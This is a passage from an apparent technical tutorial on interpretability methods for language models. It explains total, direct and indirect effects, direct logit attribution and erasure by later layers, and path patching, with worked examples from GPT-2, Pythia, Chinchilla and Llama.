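5. Search for directions or features only within components that earlier steps have identified, and compare each result with a patch on the whole component.

Wu and colleagues took a similar approach when they used DAS to look for the name-position signal in GPT-2 small. The best direction in the residual stream flipped about 11% of predictions before layer 8 and about 69% after it. The best direction in layer 8's attention output flipped 48%, while directions in MLP outputs flipped almost none. Among the layer's heads, leaving out 8.6 or 8.10 did the most harm, which matches the known circuit. But no single head could flip any predictions, and those two together flipped fewer than 20%. Because the signal was spread over several heads, testing them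 only one at a time would have made it seem absent.

A coarse patch can also hide important components whose effects cancel out. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' ABC experiment, restoring heads 10.0 and 10.10 one at a time raised the logit difference by 1.3 in total, and restoring 10.7 lowered it by 1.6. If these effects were additive, restoring all three would lower it by about 0.3, and an experimenter who patched only the layer's total attention output might not test the heads. If other evidence suggests that a layer matters, its heads are worth patching one by one even when the layer's total effect is small.

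## Total, direct and indirect effects of a component

Almost every patch described so far overwrites an activation and then lets the rest of the network recompute. The resulting change in the output combines what the component adds directly to the logits with the responses of all the later components that read it. To separate the two, the experimenter must choose which later values may change.

### Three ways to alter a component

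McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three effects using notation from causal inference. The expression do(Z = z′) means that the experimenter sets an activation Z to the value z′, whatever the earlier layers would have produced, and lets everything after it follow as usual. Let x be the prompt, Y the metric, Z the component's output and M the outputs of all later components. On an ordinary run, Z and M have the values z and m. The effects of changing z to z′ are then

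total effect = Y(x) − Y(x | do(Z = z′))

direct effect = Y(x) − Y(x | do(Z = z′, M = m))

indirect effect = Y(x) − Y(x | do(Z = z, M = m′))

where m′ is what the later components output after the experimenter has set Z to z′. (McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and choose m′ differently, which matters below.) As written, an effect is positive if the original value helps, which suits noising and ablation. For denoising, the order of subtraction has to change.

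*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for each effect. The procedures rely on the residual stream being a sum, which lets an experimenter swap one component's term at the very end.

- **Total:** overwrite the component's output and let the model run to the end.
- **Direct:** run the model normally. Just before the final normalisation, subtract the component's original output from the residual stream and add the altered one.
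- **Indirect:** overwrite the component's output and let the model run. Just before the final normalisation, subtract the altered output and add the original one back.

In the direct procedure, no later component receives the altered output. In the indirect procedure, all later components receive it, but the component's own term in the final sum keeps its original value.

A component can have a direct effect only at the position where the model makes its prediction, because information from any other position has to pass through at least one attention head. The Duplicate Token heads in the IOI circuit act at S2, so their effect on the prediction at END is entirely indirect. No components come after the last MLP layer, so its effect is entirely direct.

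Experimenters can also use the distinction to choose an intervention. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes rescaling a component's direct contribution to the logits, which does not affect later layers, and setting its output to zero in the residual stream, which also removes its effect on those layers.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a later component adds 0.5 with the first one present and 1.9 with it ablated.

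| Run | First component adds | Later component adds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| total-effect run | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| direct-effect run | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| indirect-effect run | 2 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Subtracting each altered run from the ordinary one gives a total effect of 0.6, a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.4. The component looks minor if only its total effect is considered, although it supplies most of the logit in the ordinary run. Its direct effect alone greatly overstates how much removing the component lowers the logit.

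The later component can behave differently and still produce the same three effects. Suppose it adds −1.4 when the first component is present and nothing when the first is absent. The ordinary logit is now 0.6 and the ablated logit is 0, but all three effects are unchanged. The later component now cancels part of what the first one writes, whereas in the original example it replaces part of that output when the first is ablated. McGrath and colleagues give toy models of both patterns, erasure and self-repair, in the extreme case where the total effect is exactly zero.

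In the second example, a component writes a value of 2 in a direction that doesn't directly affect the answer's logit. A later component reads this value and adds 1.5 times that value to the logit, so the logit is 3. Ablating the first component reduces the logit to 0. The direct effect is therefore 0, and the indirect and total effects are both 3. Similarly, the S-Inhibition heads matter mainly because they steer the attention of the Name Movers, so a search for important heads by direct effect alone would tend to miss them.

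### Two meanings of "direct effect"

In the mediation analysis that came from epidemiology, the prompt is the cause and the component is the mediator:

prompt → component → output (indirect)

prompt → bypass → output (direct)

"Direct" here means around the component. In most work on circuits, the component is the cause and the later components are the mediators:

component → output (direct)

component → later components → output (indirect)

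"Direct" now means straight from the component to the output. The two vocabularies divide up the same routes differently.

| Route from prompt to output | Mediation analysis | Circuit work |
|---|---|---|
| through the component, then straight to the logits | indirect | direct |
| through the component, then through later components | indirect | indirect |
| around the component | direct | not part of the component's effect |

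An ordinary activation patch covers the first two rows. Vig and colleagues therefore call its result an indirect effect of the prompt, while McGrath and colleagues call it a total effect of the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "pure direct effect" for the bypass effect, which does not measure what the component itself writes to the logits.

A paper's citations don't reliably show which meaning it uses. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) cites Pearl for direct and indirect effects but measures the effects of a component, as in circuit work. Checking what the experimenter changed and what stayed fixed is safer than relying on citations.

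From here on, "direct" and "indirect" have their circuit meanings.

### Why noising and denoising agree on direct effects

Noising and denoising the same head can give very different total effects, but they give the same direct effect if the final normalisation uses the same divisor in both runs.

Let c₁ be the component's clean output at the final position and c₀ its corrupted output. Let r₁ and r₀ be the sums of everything else in the final residual stream in the clean and corrupted runs. The vector d converts the stream into a logit difference, and s is the divisor.

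noising direct effect = d · (c₁ + r₁) / s − d · (c₀ + r₁) / s = d · (c₁ − c₀) / s

denoising direct effect = d · (c₁ + r₀) / s − d · (c₀ + r₀) / s = d · (c₁ − c₀) / s

The background, r₁ or r₀, cancels because the map from the stream to the logit difference is affine once s is fixed.

Researchers often fix the divisor at its value in the run they are analysing, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* does. The clean and corrupted runs then have different divisors. If the corrupted run's divisor is 5% larger, the denoising direct effect will be about 5% smaller than the noising one.

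With a common divisor, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects in each direction. Subtracting one direction from the other removes the direct effect:

interaction term = noising indirect effect − denoising indirect effect

The interaction term therefore measures how differently the later components respond to the same change on clean and corrupted backgrounds. If the divisor can vary, it also contributes to the term.

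With ABC names, the Name Mover head 9.9 had a much larger effect by denoising than by noising. Unless the divisors differ greatly, most of this gap must therefore come from later components, which offset more of the head's contribution, or reinforce less of it, when the rest of the run is clean.

Direct effects are therefore a more stable basis for comparing components than total effects, because they exclude every effect that depends on the background. For an early head, this may exclude everything it does.

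### When the parts don't add up to the total

The direct procedure changes the component's own term in the final sum, the indirect procedure changes the later components' terms, and the total procedure changes both. If the metric is a fixed weighted sum of those terms, the direct and indirect effects must add up to the total. This can fail in several ways.

Patching a component changes the normalisation. Suppose the final stream has two coordinates, x and a constant 3, and the logit difference is 10x divided by the length of the vector, √(x² + 9). One component adds 3 to x and a later one adds 1. When the first is ablated, both add 0.

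| | Direct | Indirect | Direct + indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| divisor recomputed | 4.84 | 0.93 | 5.77 | 8 |
| divisor fixed at 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The problem is usually much smaller in a large model, where one component is a small part of the final vector. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) report that patching a single component barely changes the divisor in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, because the last layers mostly determine the divisor. They warn that this may not hold when an experimenter sets components in those layers to zero.

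**The metric isn't linear in the logits.** In the first worked example, if the only competing answer has a logit of 0, the direct effect on the probability of the right answer is 30.2 percentage points and the indirect effect is −5.6. These add up to 24.6, but the total effect is 5.4.

**The later components take their values from the prompt that supplied the patch,** while the component keeps its original value. McGrath and colleagues formally define the indirect effect this way. The later components' values then reflect everything that differs between the prompts, including information that never passed through the component. If the later component in the first worked example adds −1 on the other prompt, the indirect effect by this definition is 2.5 − (2 − 1) = 1.5 instead of −1.4. Adding the direct effect of 2 gives 3.5, but the total effect is 0.6. Gould and colleagues' procedure avoids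 this mismatch because the later components respond only to the altered component.

An experimenter can freeze only some of the later computation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching a whole hidden state kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. This suggests that most of the effect doesn't depend on changes in where later heads attend. But that 90% may still include indirect effects, because the heads could still copy different values and the MLPs could still respond.

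Poonia and Jain define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, so the two always add up to the total. But the indirect effect then includes whatever the normalisation does.

Adding total effects across components can count the same contribution twice. In the second worked example, ablating either component lowers the logit by 3. Their total effects add up to 6 although the logit is only 3, because the early component's total effect already includes what the later one writes. Direct effects avoid this double counting, and with a fixed divisor they add up to the logit of the ordinary run, apart from constants and the embedding's contribution. But they don't predict the effect of patching several components at once. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sums direct contributions over sets of heads and explicitly doesn't assume that the sum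 equals the effect of intervening on them, because of the normalisation and interactions in later layers.

### A successor head in Pythia-1.4B

Direct and total effects sometimes support the same conclusion. Gould and colleagues studied successor heads, attention heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They ran the language model Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text and ablated head 12.0. Wherever this increased the model's loss (the negative log probability of the correct next token), they classified what the head had been doing. The table shows the share of the increase that came from successorship.

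| Effect | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |

Successorship was the largest of the four defined behaviours by both direct and total effect. It ranked behind "greater-than" behaviour by indirect effect, where "greater-than" means that the head promotes some later item in the sequence, such as "third" after "first". The head therefore seems to carry out succession mostly by writing directly to the logits.

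The percentages can't establish Gould and colleagues' further claim that the direct effect is the largest of the three. Each percentage is a share of the loss increase under its own kind of ablation, so 6.5% of a large increase could be more than 38.2% of a small one. This is also why the direct and indirect shares don't add up to the total share.

(The paper's main text describes the direct measurement using the steps that its appendix gives for the indirect one. This is probably a slip, since the appendix reports only 6.5% for the indirect procedure.)

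### Direct and total effects in a 70B model

Lieberum and colleagues found less agreement between direct and total effects in Chinchilla when they studied how the model chooses the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. For each attention head and MLP layer, they computed its direct contribution to the correct letter's logit, minus its average contribution to the logits of A, B, C and D. With a fixed divisor, one run per prompt gives the direct contribution of every component, whereas total effects need a separate run for each component.

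Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. Lieberum and colleagues then measured the total effects of these 45 by denoising. They copied each component's output from a run on one question into a run on another with a different correct letter, and recorded how much the logit of the first question's correct letter rose relative to the average logit of the four letters. The total effects followed the direct effects "only somewhat".

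The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this. They suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong, or that the result might be an artefact of mixing two prompts or fixing the divisor.

The two measurements also use different baselines. The direct effect compares a component's output with zero, while the total effect compares it with the component's output on another question. This difference probably doesn't explain the shortfall. Suppose a head adds 4 to the correct letter and nothing to the others. Relative to the average across letters, its direct effect is 4 − 1 = 3. Before the patch, the head adds 4 to a different letter, which puts the target letter at −1. The patch moves it from −1 to 3, a change of 4, so this head's total effect should be larger than its direct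 effect unless later components counteract it.

Head 24.18 showed the opposite pattern. Its total effect was far larger than its direct effect because it moves information from the text of the correct answer to the final position, where other heads use it in their queries to find the matching letter. Lieberum and colleagues chose the 45 components for their large direct effects, so the comparison would have left out any component with a large indirect effect and almost no direct one.

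### Early MLPs and personas

Poonia and Jain made a more recent comparison in Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model. They told the model to answer multiple-choice questions as a particular kind of student, such as "good student" or "Asian student", and selected questions that it answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with another. They then denoised one layer at a time. Among the MLPs, layers 1–3 had the largest total effects, but only layers near the end of the network had any direct effect. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers' effect is purely indirect.

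The lack of a direct effect from the early MLPs is not very surprising. Patching the first MLP only at the persona word had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position. The persona word comes before the final position, so nothing written there can have a direct effect.

Poonia and Jain's evidence about which later components carry the effect is more informative. They had identified several heads in later layers that attend strongly to words for racial identities. When they replaced early MLP activations from a racial persona with those from a persona such as "good student", most of these heads attended much less to the persona word. This supports a route from the early MLPs through the attention of later heads, but it doesn't show how much of the total effect follows that route.

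## Direct logit attribution and erasure by later layers

Direct logit attribution estimates the direct effect of every component from a single forward pass, without patching. It splits a logit, or the difference between two logits, into one contribution per component. These contributions correctly describe what each component adds to the final sum, but they can be misleading about which components are responsible for a prediction, for example when later layers cancel what an earlier component wrote.

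### Each component's share

Let r be the final residual stream at the last position and s the divisor in the final normalisation. The division is the only non-linear step between r and the logits, so an experimenter can fold the other steps into the unembedding matrix in advance. Each token t then has a direction u(t):

logit of t = u(t) · r / s + constant

For the difference between "Mary" and "John", the direction is d = u(Mary) − u(John). Because r is a sum, the logit difference splits into one term for the embedding and one for each component. A component with output c contributes

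share of the logit difference = d · c / s

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, with u(Mary) = (1, 2) and u(John) = (2, −1), so d = (−1, 3). The embedding and three components add up to (3, 4), and the divisor is the length of that vector, 5.

| | Output | Share of "Mary" | Share of "John" | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Head A | (1, 3) | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
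| Head B | (2, −1) | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| MLP | (−1, 2) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

For example, head A's share of the difference is (−1 × 1 + 3 × 3) / 5 = 1.6. The four shares add up exactly to the model's logit difference.

### One logit, a difference or a centred logit

Head B adds 1 to the logit of "John" and nothing to the logit of "Mary", so it lowers the logit difference by 1. An experimenter who looked only at the logit of "Mary", the correct answer, would miss this effect.

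A logit difference has the opposite blind spot, since it cancels anything that promotes both names. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, point out that this leaves out half of the John and Mary task, which is working out that the next word should be a name at all. They studied how the language model Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and they used the centred logit of the correct answer. Centring means subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary:

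centred share = (u(t) − average u) · c / s

This removes any contribution that raises all logits equally, since that can't change the probabilities, but keeps contributions that promote countries as a group. Chughtai and colleagues found several heads that promote many countries regardless of which landmark the prompt mentions. Most of these heads' contribution would cancel out in a logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain".

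### Holding the normalisation fixed

The shares add up because they all use the divisor from the ordinary run. If head A's output were missing from the final sum, the stream would be (2, 1), its length would be 2.24, and the logit difference would be 0.45. The exact direct effect of removing head A is therefore 1.35, not 1.6.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalisation and compared the result with the head's attributed share. The average error was 49% of the average size of the exact effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

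That figure applies to the logit of a single token, and the error may be smaller for a logit difference. Changing the divisor rescales the whole logit, so the error is proportional to what the rest of the stream contributes to that logit. When two tokens have similar logits, most of this error cancels in the difference. Some reassurance also comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studies the completion of year ranges. It compares attributed scores for neurons with direct effects from path patching and reports the same findings, with different magnitudes.

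Baroni and colleagues also made attribution exact by fine-tuning GPT-2 models while replacing the normalisation divisors with constants, one at a time. The converted GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.08 on held-out web text, compared with 3.01 for a control model fine-tuned for just as long with its normalisation intact. But the converted models are overconfident, and their internals are only similar to the originals', so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

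Fixing the divisor can also hide a component's whole function. The last MLP of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but affect all logits almost equally. Replacing the activations of three of them with their averages increased the original model's loss, but had no effect in the version without normalisation. These neurons work by changing the divisor, so direct logit attribution would attribute almost none of any logit difference to them.

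### Splitting a head's share by source token

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so its share splits further. If the head gives position j an attention weight w, v is the value vector there and O is the head's output matrix, then

share from position j = w × (d · Ov) / s

Chughtai and colleagues introduced this split to separate heads that read the subject of a fact ("The Colosseum") from heads that read the relation ("is in the country of"). They called a head a subject head if its average attribution from the subject's tokens was more than ten times that from the relation's tokens, and a relation head if the reverse was true. They called the rest mixed heads, and acknowledged that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Subject heads contribute much the same facts regardless of the relation in the prompt. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when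 the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

The split shows which position a head copied from, but the information there may have come from elsewhere. Earlier heads may have copied information about the Colosseum to the relation's tokens before a late head attends to them. Chughtai and colleagues saw signs of this in the mixed heads and warn that the split may mislead on long prompts, where models have more intermediate positions for storing information. The formula also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't measure the effect of whatever made the head attend to a position.

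### The logit lens

Direct logit attribution extends the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens takes the residual stream after some layer and applies the final normalisation and unembedding to it. The result is what the model would predict if no later layer added anything.

If the logit lens divides every intermediate stream by the same number, it gives a running total of the shares. In the two-dimensional example, if the components act in the order of the table, the logit difference starts at −0.2, rises to 1.4 after head A, falls to 0.4 after head B and ends at 1.8. In practice, the logit lens usually normalises each intermediate stream by its own size, so the steps between layers don't exactly match the shares.

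Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. The intermediate predictions began to approach the final one only around the middle of the network. Before that, the residual stream mostly holds information that the unembedding matrix can't decode into a prediction, so an early component's small share of the logit is weak evidence that it is unimportant.

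### Shares compared with patches

As in the Chinchilla study, a component's share is measured relative to zero, while the effect of a patch is measured relative to the component's output on another prompt. If a head adds 1 to the "Mary" minus "John" logit difference on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, its share is 1, but patching it has no direct effect. If a head adds 1.5 on the clean prompt and −1.5 on the swapped-name prompt, its share on the clean prompt is 1.5, but the direct effect of patching it is 3.

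Apart from differences in the divisor, the direct effect of patching a component is its share in the clean run minus its share in the corrupted run. Two forward passes are enough to compute this for every component. Shares and patch effects use different baselines, so they shouldn't be ranked together.

### Accounting for a prediction in one pass

Direct logit attribution takes little enough compute to use inside a working system, because one forward pass gives every share. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* to make chatbots obey a system instruction, such as "answer in English", over a conflicting instruction from the user. Their method runs the prompt through the model once to find the heads where the user's instruction has a larger share of the first predicted token's logit than the system's instruction does. It then scales up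 the value vectors of the system's instruction in those heads and scales down those of the user's. In one test with Llama 3.1 70B, the proportion of answers that obeyed the system's instruction rose from 4.9% to 92.0%.

Zeng and colleagues ignore the normalisation when they compute the shares, which hardly matters here because it divides both instructions' shares by the same number. The benchmark results are good evidence for the intervention as a whole, but weaker evidence that the shares are accurate, because the edited values also affect later layers.

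The shares also need careful interpretation when many of them cancel. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) computed them for individual neurons and individual channels of attention heads in eighteen models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the median model, the negative shares added up to about seven times the net logit. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 46,080 of these neurons and channels, the 53 largest shares added up to 90% of the net logit, whereas it took 23,971 shares to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values.

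Oskin argues that the smaller count is the right one and that the cancelling shares mostly reflect the model organising its residual stream. The arithmetic alone doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the remaining parts nearly cancel each other, and parts that cancel can each still matter. When Oskin removed 4, 16 or 64 of the parts with the largest shares, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42–50% of their combined share. The attribution was exact for the ordinary run but couldn't be used to predict how the rest of the model would respond to the removals.

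### Erasure in GELU-4L

Cancellation is most misleading when one component functions to erase another's output. Elhage and colleagues speculated that this might be common, because the components of a transformer together have far more dimensions than the residual stream they share. Some heads and MLP layers might free up space by deleting information that later layers no longer need. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) includes a short proof that a feed-forward layer can, in principle, delete a stored vector by reading it and writing its negative.

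*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a case of erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. By the paper's definition, erasure happens when a component writes to the stream, later components use its output, and another component then reads that output and writes its negative.

To track how much of a component's output b remains in a vector a, they calculate the projection ratio:

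projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

If b = (2, 0) and a = (0.5, 3), the ratio is 0.25, so a quarter of b remains in a, whatever else a contains. A ratio of 1 means all of b is present in a. When a is the output of another component, a negative ratio means that output points partly in the direction opposite to b.

Janiak and colleagues calculated the ratio for every component on 300 random samples of the model's training data. The clearest case was head 0.2 (head 2 in layer 0). Its median ratio was about 1 after the head wrote to the stream, stayed near 1 through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after layer 2's attention heads. Six of those eight heads, 2.2 to 2.7, consistently wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of its output, with a middle range from 70% to 113%.

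The opposite directions could be a coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues tested whether the later heads were responding to head 0.2. They subtracted head 0.2's output from the stream that the six heads use to compute their values, and changed nothing else. This raised the ratio after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on this route. The ratio still fell after that point, which suggests that later components also contribute to the erasure.

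Direct logit attribution scores the head that writes a signal separately from the later heads that erase it, so it gives them large contributions of opposite sign, even though these mostly cancel.

Janiak and colleagues calculated the heads' shares of the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 text samples. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on head 0.2, which they calculated as the heads' ordinary output minus their output when the route from head 0.2 was cut. The share of head 0.2 and the combined share of the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70. The fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the apparent contribution of head 0.2.

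This is less than the 90.7% they removed as measured by projection ratio, but the two figures measure different things. The ratio covers the head's whole output, while the slope covers only the direction that separates two particular tokens and excludes any erasing output that doesn't depend on the route.

### Four misleading attributions

To show how this could mislead someone, Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding directions line up with head 0.2's usual output. They chose four and, for each, wrote a prompt that makes that token the model's top prediction.

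| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| the start of a Python class, up to "def" | double underscore | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

Under direct logit attribution, head 0.2 accounts for a substantial share of all four logit differences. An experimenter could easily conclude that the head associates "bottom" with "top", or "State" with "Michigan".

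To test this, Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with its input from unrelated text of the same length, using 300 different texts. The head's share hardly changed, whereas it should have fallen sharply if the head were working out the answer from the prompt. For comparison, they repeated the test on the four other heads with the largest shares for each prompt, and those shares changed a great deal.

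The test rules out the explanation that the head infers "bottom" from the cupboard. It doesn't demonstrate erasure, because a head that always slightly favoured "bottom" would give the same result even if no later head removed its output. The evidence for erasure comes from the projection ratios and the intervention on the later heads' values. The test also measured attributed shares in both runs, not the change in the model's actual output.

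These prompts show that attribution can mislead, but not how often, because Janiak and colleagues chose the tokens to match what the head writes. They also acknowledge that they studied one head in one small model.

### Correcting for erasure

The most direct remedy is to treat a writing component and the components that erase its output as one unit and add their shares. Finding candidates takes little compute, because projection ratios need only the activations from an ordinary run. But confirming that one component responds to another requires an intervention for each pair or group. The experimenter also has to isolate the part of each erasing head's output that does the erasing, since the head may have other functions.

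Measuring total effects for the components with the largest attribution shares may be simpler, and Janiak and colleagues recommend combining attribution with activation patching. A large share with a small total effect suggests erasure, but self-repair can produce the same pattern. Projection ratios from an ordinary run help distinguish the two, because erasure is visible before any intervention.

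Averaging over prompts with different correct answers takes little extra work. Head 0.2 favours "bottom" over "top" whether or not "bottom" is correct, so its shares should roughly cancel over a set in which each word is the answer half the time. Subtracting the share on a corrupted prompt removes the same constant bias. If a component's output depends on the prompt but later layers erase that output, neither method removes the component's share.

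*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, the tuned lens, which learns an affine map for each layer that converts the residual stream into the form it has at the last layer before the unembedding. If later layers regularly erase some direction, the map can learn to ignore it.

A tuned lens has to be trained for each model, and the lens itself then has to be interpreted. Oskin avoids learned lenses for this reason. A more basic problem is that a tuned lens learns what usually follows from a whole residual stream, not what one component causes, and its training doesn't ensure that it works on a single component's output. Information in the lens's output also may not affect the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked three vision-language models yes-or-no questions about pictures and could recover from the tuned lens many details that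 the questions never mentioned.

### Erasure in larger models

Evidence from much larger models suggests that later layers partly reverse earlier ones, although it mostly concerns whole layers. Csordás and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the output of each layer of Llama 3.1 70B and the residual stream it was added to. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. After a short initial phase, it was mostly negative through the first half of the network, as we would expect if those layers were erasing information. It turned positive around the middle.

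The evidence comes from ten problems. Csordás and colleagues note that the similarity can't show whether a layer adds new information while erasing or strengthening something else. A negative value also doesn't show which earlier output the layer is removing.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of pairs of layers instead. Over about 100,000 tokens of text, the cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned. The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families they tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), but not in GPT-2 or Phi. OLMo lacked the pattern early in training and developed it gradually, so the models learn it.

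To check that the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's output up and down before passing it to the second. The second layer's opposition grew nearly linearly with the size of that output. They then measured the second layer's response to small changes in different directions. Many of the strongest directions in the first layer's output had a response near −1, where −1 means that the second layer cancels the change completely. Others had a response around +0.5, so the second layer reinforces changes in those directions.

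Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several interpretations of a token and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. For example, at "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but the right one. They did not test this hypothesis.

This erasure is weaker than in GELU-4L. If two adjacent layers write vectors of similar length, a cosine similarity of −0.2 means that the second removes about 20% of the first's output, compared with about 90% for head 0.2. But the GPT-2 result doesn't rule out erasure of individual heads. A layer's average could include a few heads that later layers erase almost completely and many that they don't erase. Comparing adjacent layers could also miss erasure that skips a layer, as in GELU-4L, where layer 2 removes what layer 0 wrote.

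The risk that attribution misleads probably depends on the component's depth. Patrawala and colleagues found the strongest reversal in the first two-thirds of each network. In Oskin's GPT-2-sized model, a vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction in the final residual stream, while one added in the last third kept up to eight-tenths. A large share is therefore more trustworthy for a late component than for an early one, whose output later layers may have erased.

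## Path patching and effects that pass through later components

The S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit write little towards either name, yet GPT-2 small does the task badly without them. When Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the logits, only five heads stood out, and all five were Name Movers or Negative Name Movers. But giving the four S-Inhibition heads their outputs from a prompt with the other name as its subject took the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, a total effect of 6.71. Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit in isolation, with every head outside it set to its average output. Replacing the S-Inhibition heads with their averages as well lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 0.24. (The paper's main text implies about 3.1, not 2.62, for the intact circuit.)

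These heads matter because they determine where the Name Movers attend. Direct logit attribution leaves out that influence, and ordinary activation patching includes it but doesn't show which path it follows. Path patching measures the effect of one component on another along a chosen path.

### The algorithm

The experimenter chooses a sender, which is the head whose output will change, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final residual stream. Wang and colleagues used IOI sentences as the original prompts and ABC versions of those sentences as the new prompts.

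1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the new prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, and let the MLP layers and normalisation recompute.
3. During this run, record the value each receiver would take, given the altered residual stream.
4. Run the model on the original prompt once more with the sender back at its original output. Overwrite only the receivers, using the recorded values, and let everything after them recompute.
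5. Compare the logit difference with that of the ordinary run.

Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The runs in step 1 can be reused for every sender, so each additional sender requires two more runs.

Step 2 removes every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head but keeps the routes through MLP layers. Suppose corrupting the sender lowers its output by 2. Between the sender and the receiver, an MLP adds half of the sender's output, and another head adds an amount equal to the sender's output.

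| Held at original values | Fall in the receiver's input |
|---|---|
| nothing | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 |
| other heads (Wang and colleagues) | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| other heads and MLPs | 2 |

Wang and colleagues call the effect in the second row direct. When the receiver is the final residual stream, their "direct effect" includes the responses of all the later MLPs, which the strict definition excludes. Including them makes sense for studying which heads communicate with each other, since only heads move information between positions. Because the MLPs are non-linear, noising and denoising can disagree about this effect even when the final divisor is fixed.

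When there are several receivers, step 4 sets them all to recorded values, so a change in Name Mover 9.9 can't affect the query of Name Mover 10.0. Later Name Movers do depend on earlier ones, so Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching to measure the effect of the S-Inhibition heads as a group.

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and used the heads they found at each step as the receivers for the next.

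| Receiver | Senders with a clear effect |
|---|---|
| final residual stream at END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (helpful); 10.7, 11.10 (harmful) |
| queries of the Name Movers at END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| values of the S-Inhibition heads at S2 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| keys of the S-Inhibition heads at S2 | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| keys of the Induction heads at the token after S1 | 2.2, 4.11 |

At the second step, Wang and colleagues looked only at the Name Movers' queries. The values seemed to need no explanation, because these heads copy whatever they attend to. The keys at "John" and "Mary" in the first clause can't contain information about which name will be repeated, because those positions have no access to later tokens. This is a good argument for starting with the queries, but they didn't run path patching on the keys and values to confirm it.

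They then simultaneously patched the paths from all four S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers' queries. The Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which explains how the S-Inhibition heads can have a large total effect despite having little direct effect.

Along this route, the heads send both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. A simple sum fits the results that Wang and colleagues got by altering one or both of these signals:

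logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is inverted. The name signal is 0 when the name is random. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference.

The position signal comes from the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Altering only the position information in their outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering the S-Inhibition heads did. Altering only the name information had less than 8% of that effect. The S-Inhibition heads presumably get the name from the residual stream at S2, where the token is "John".

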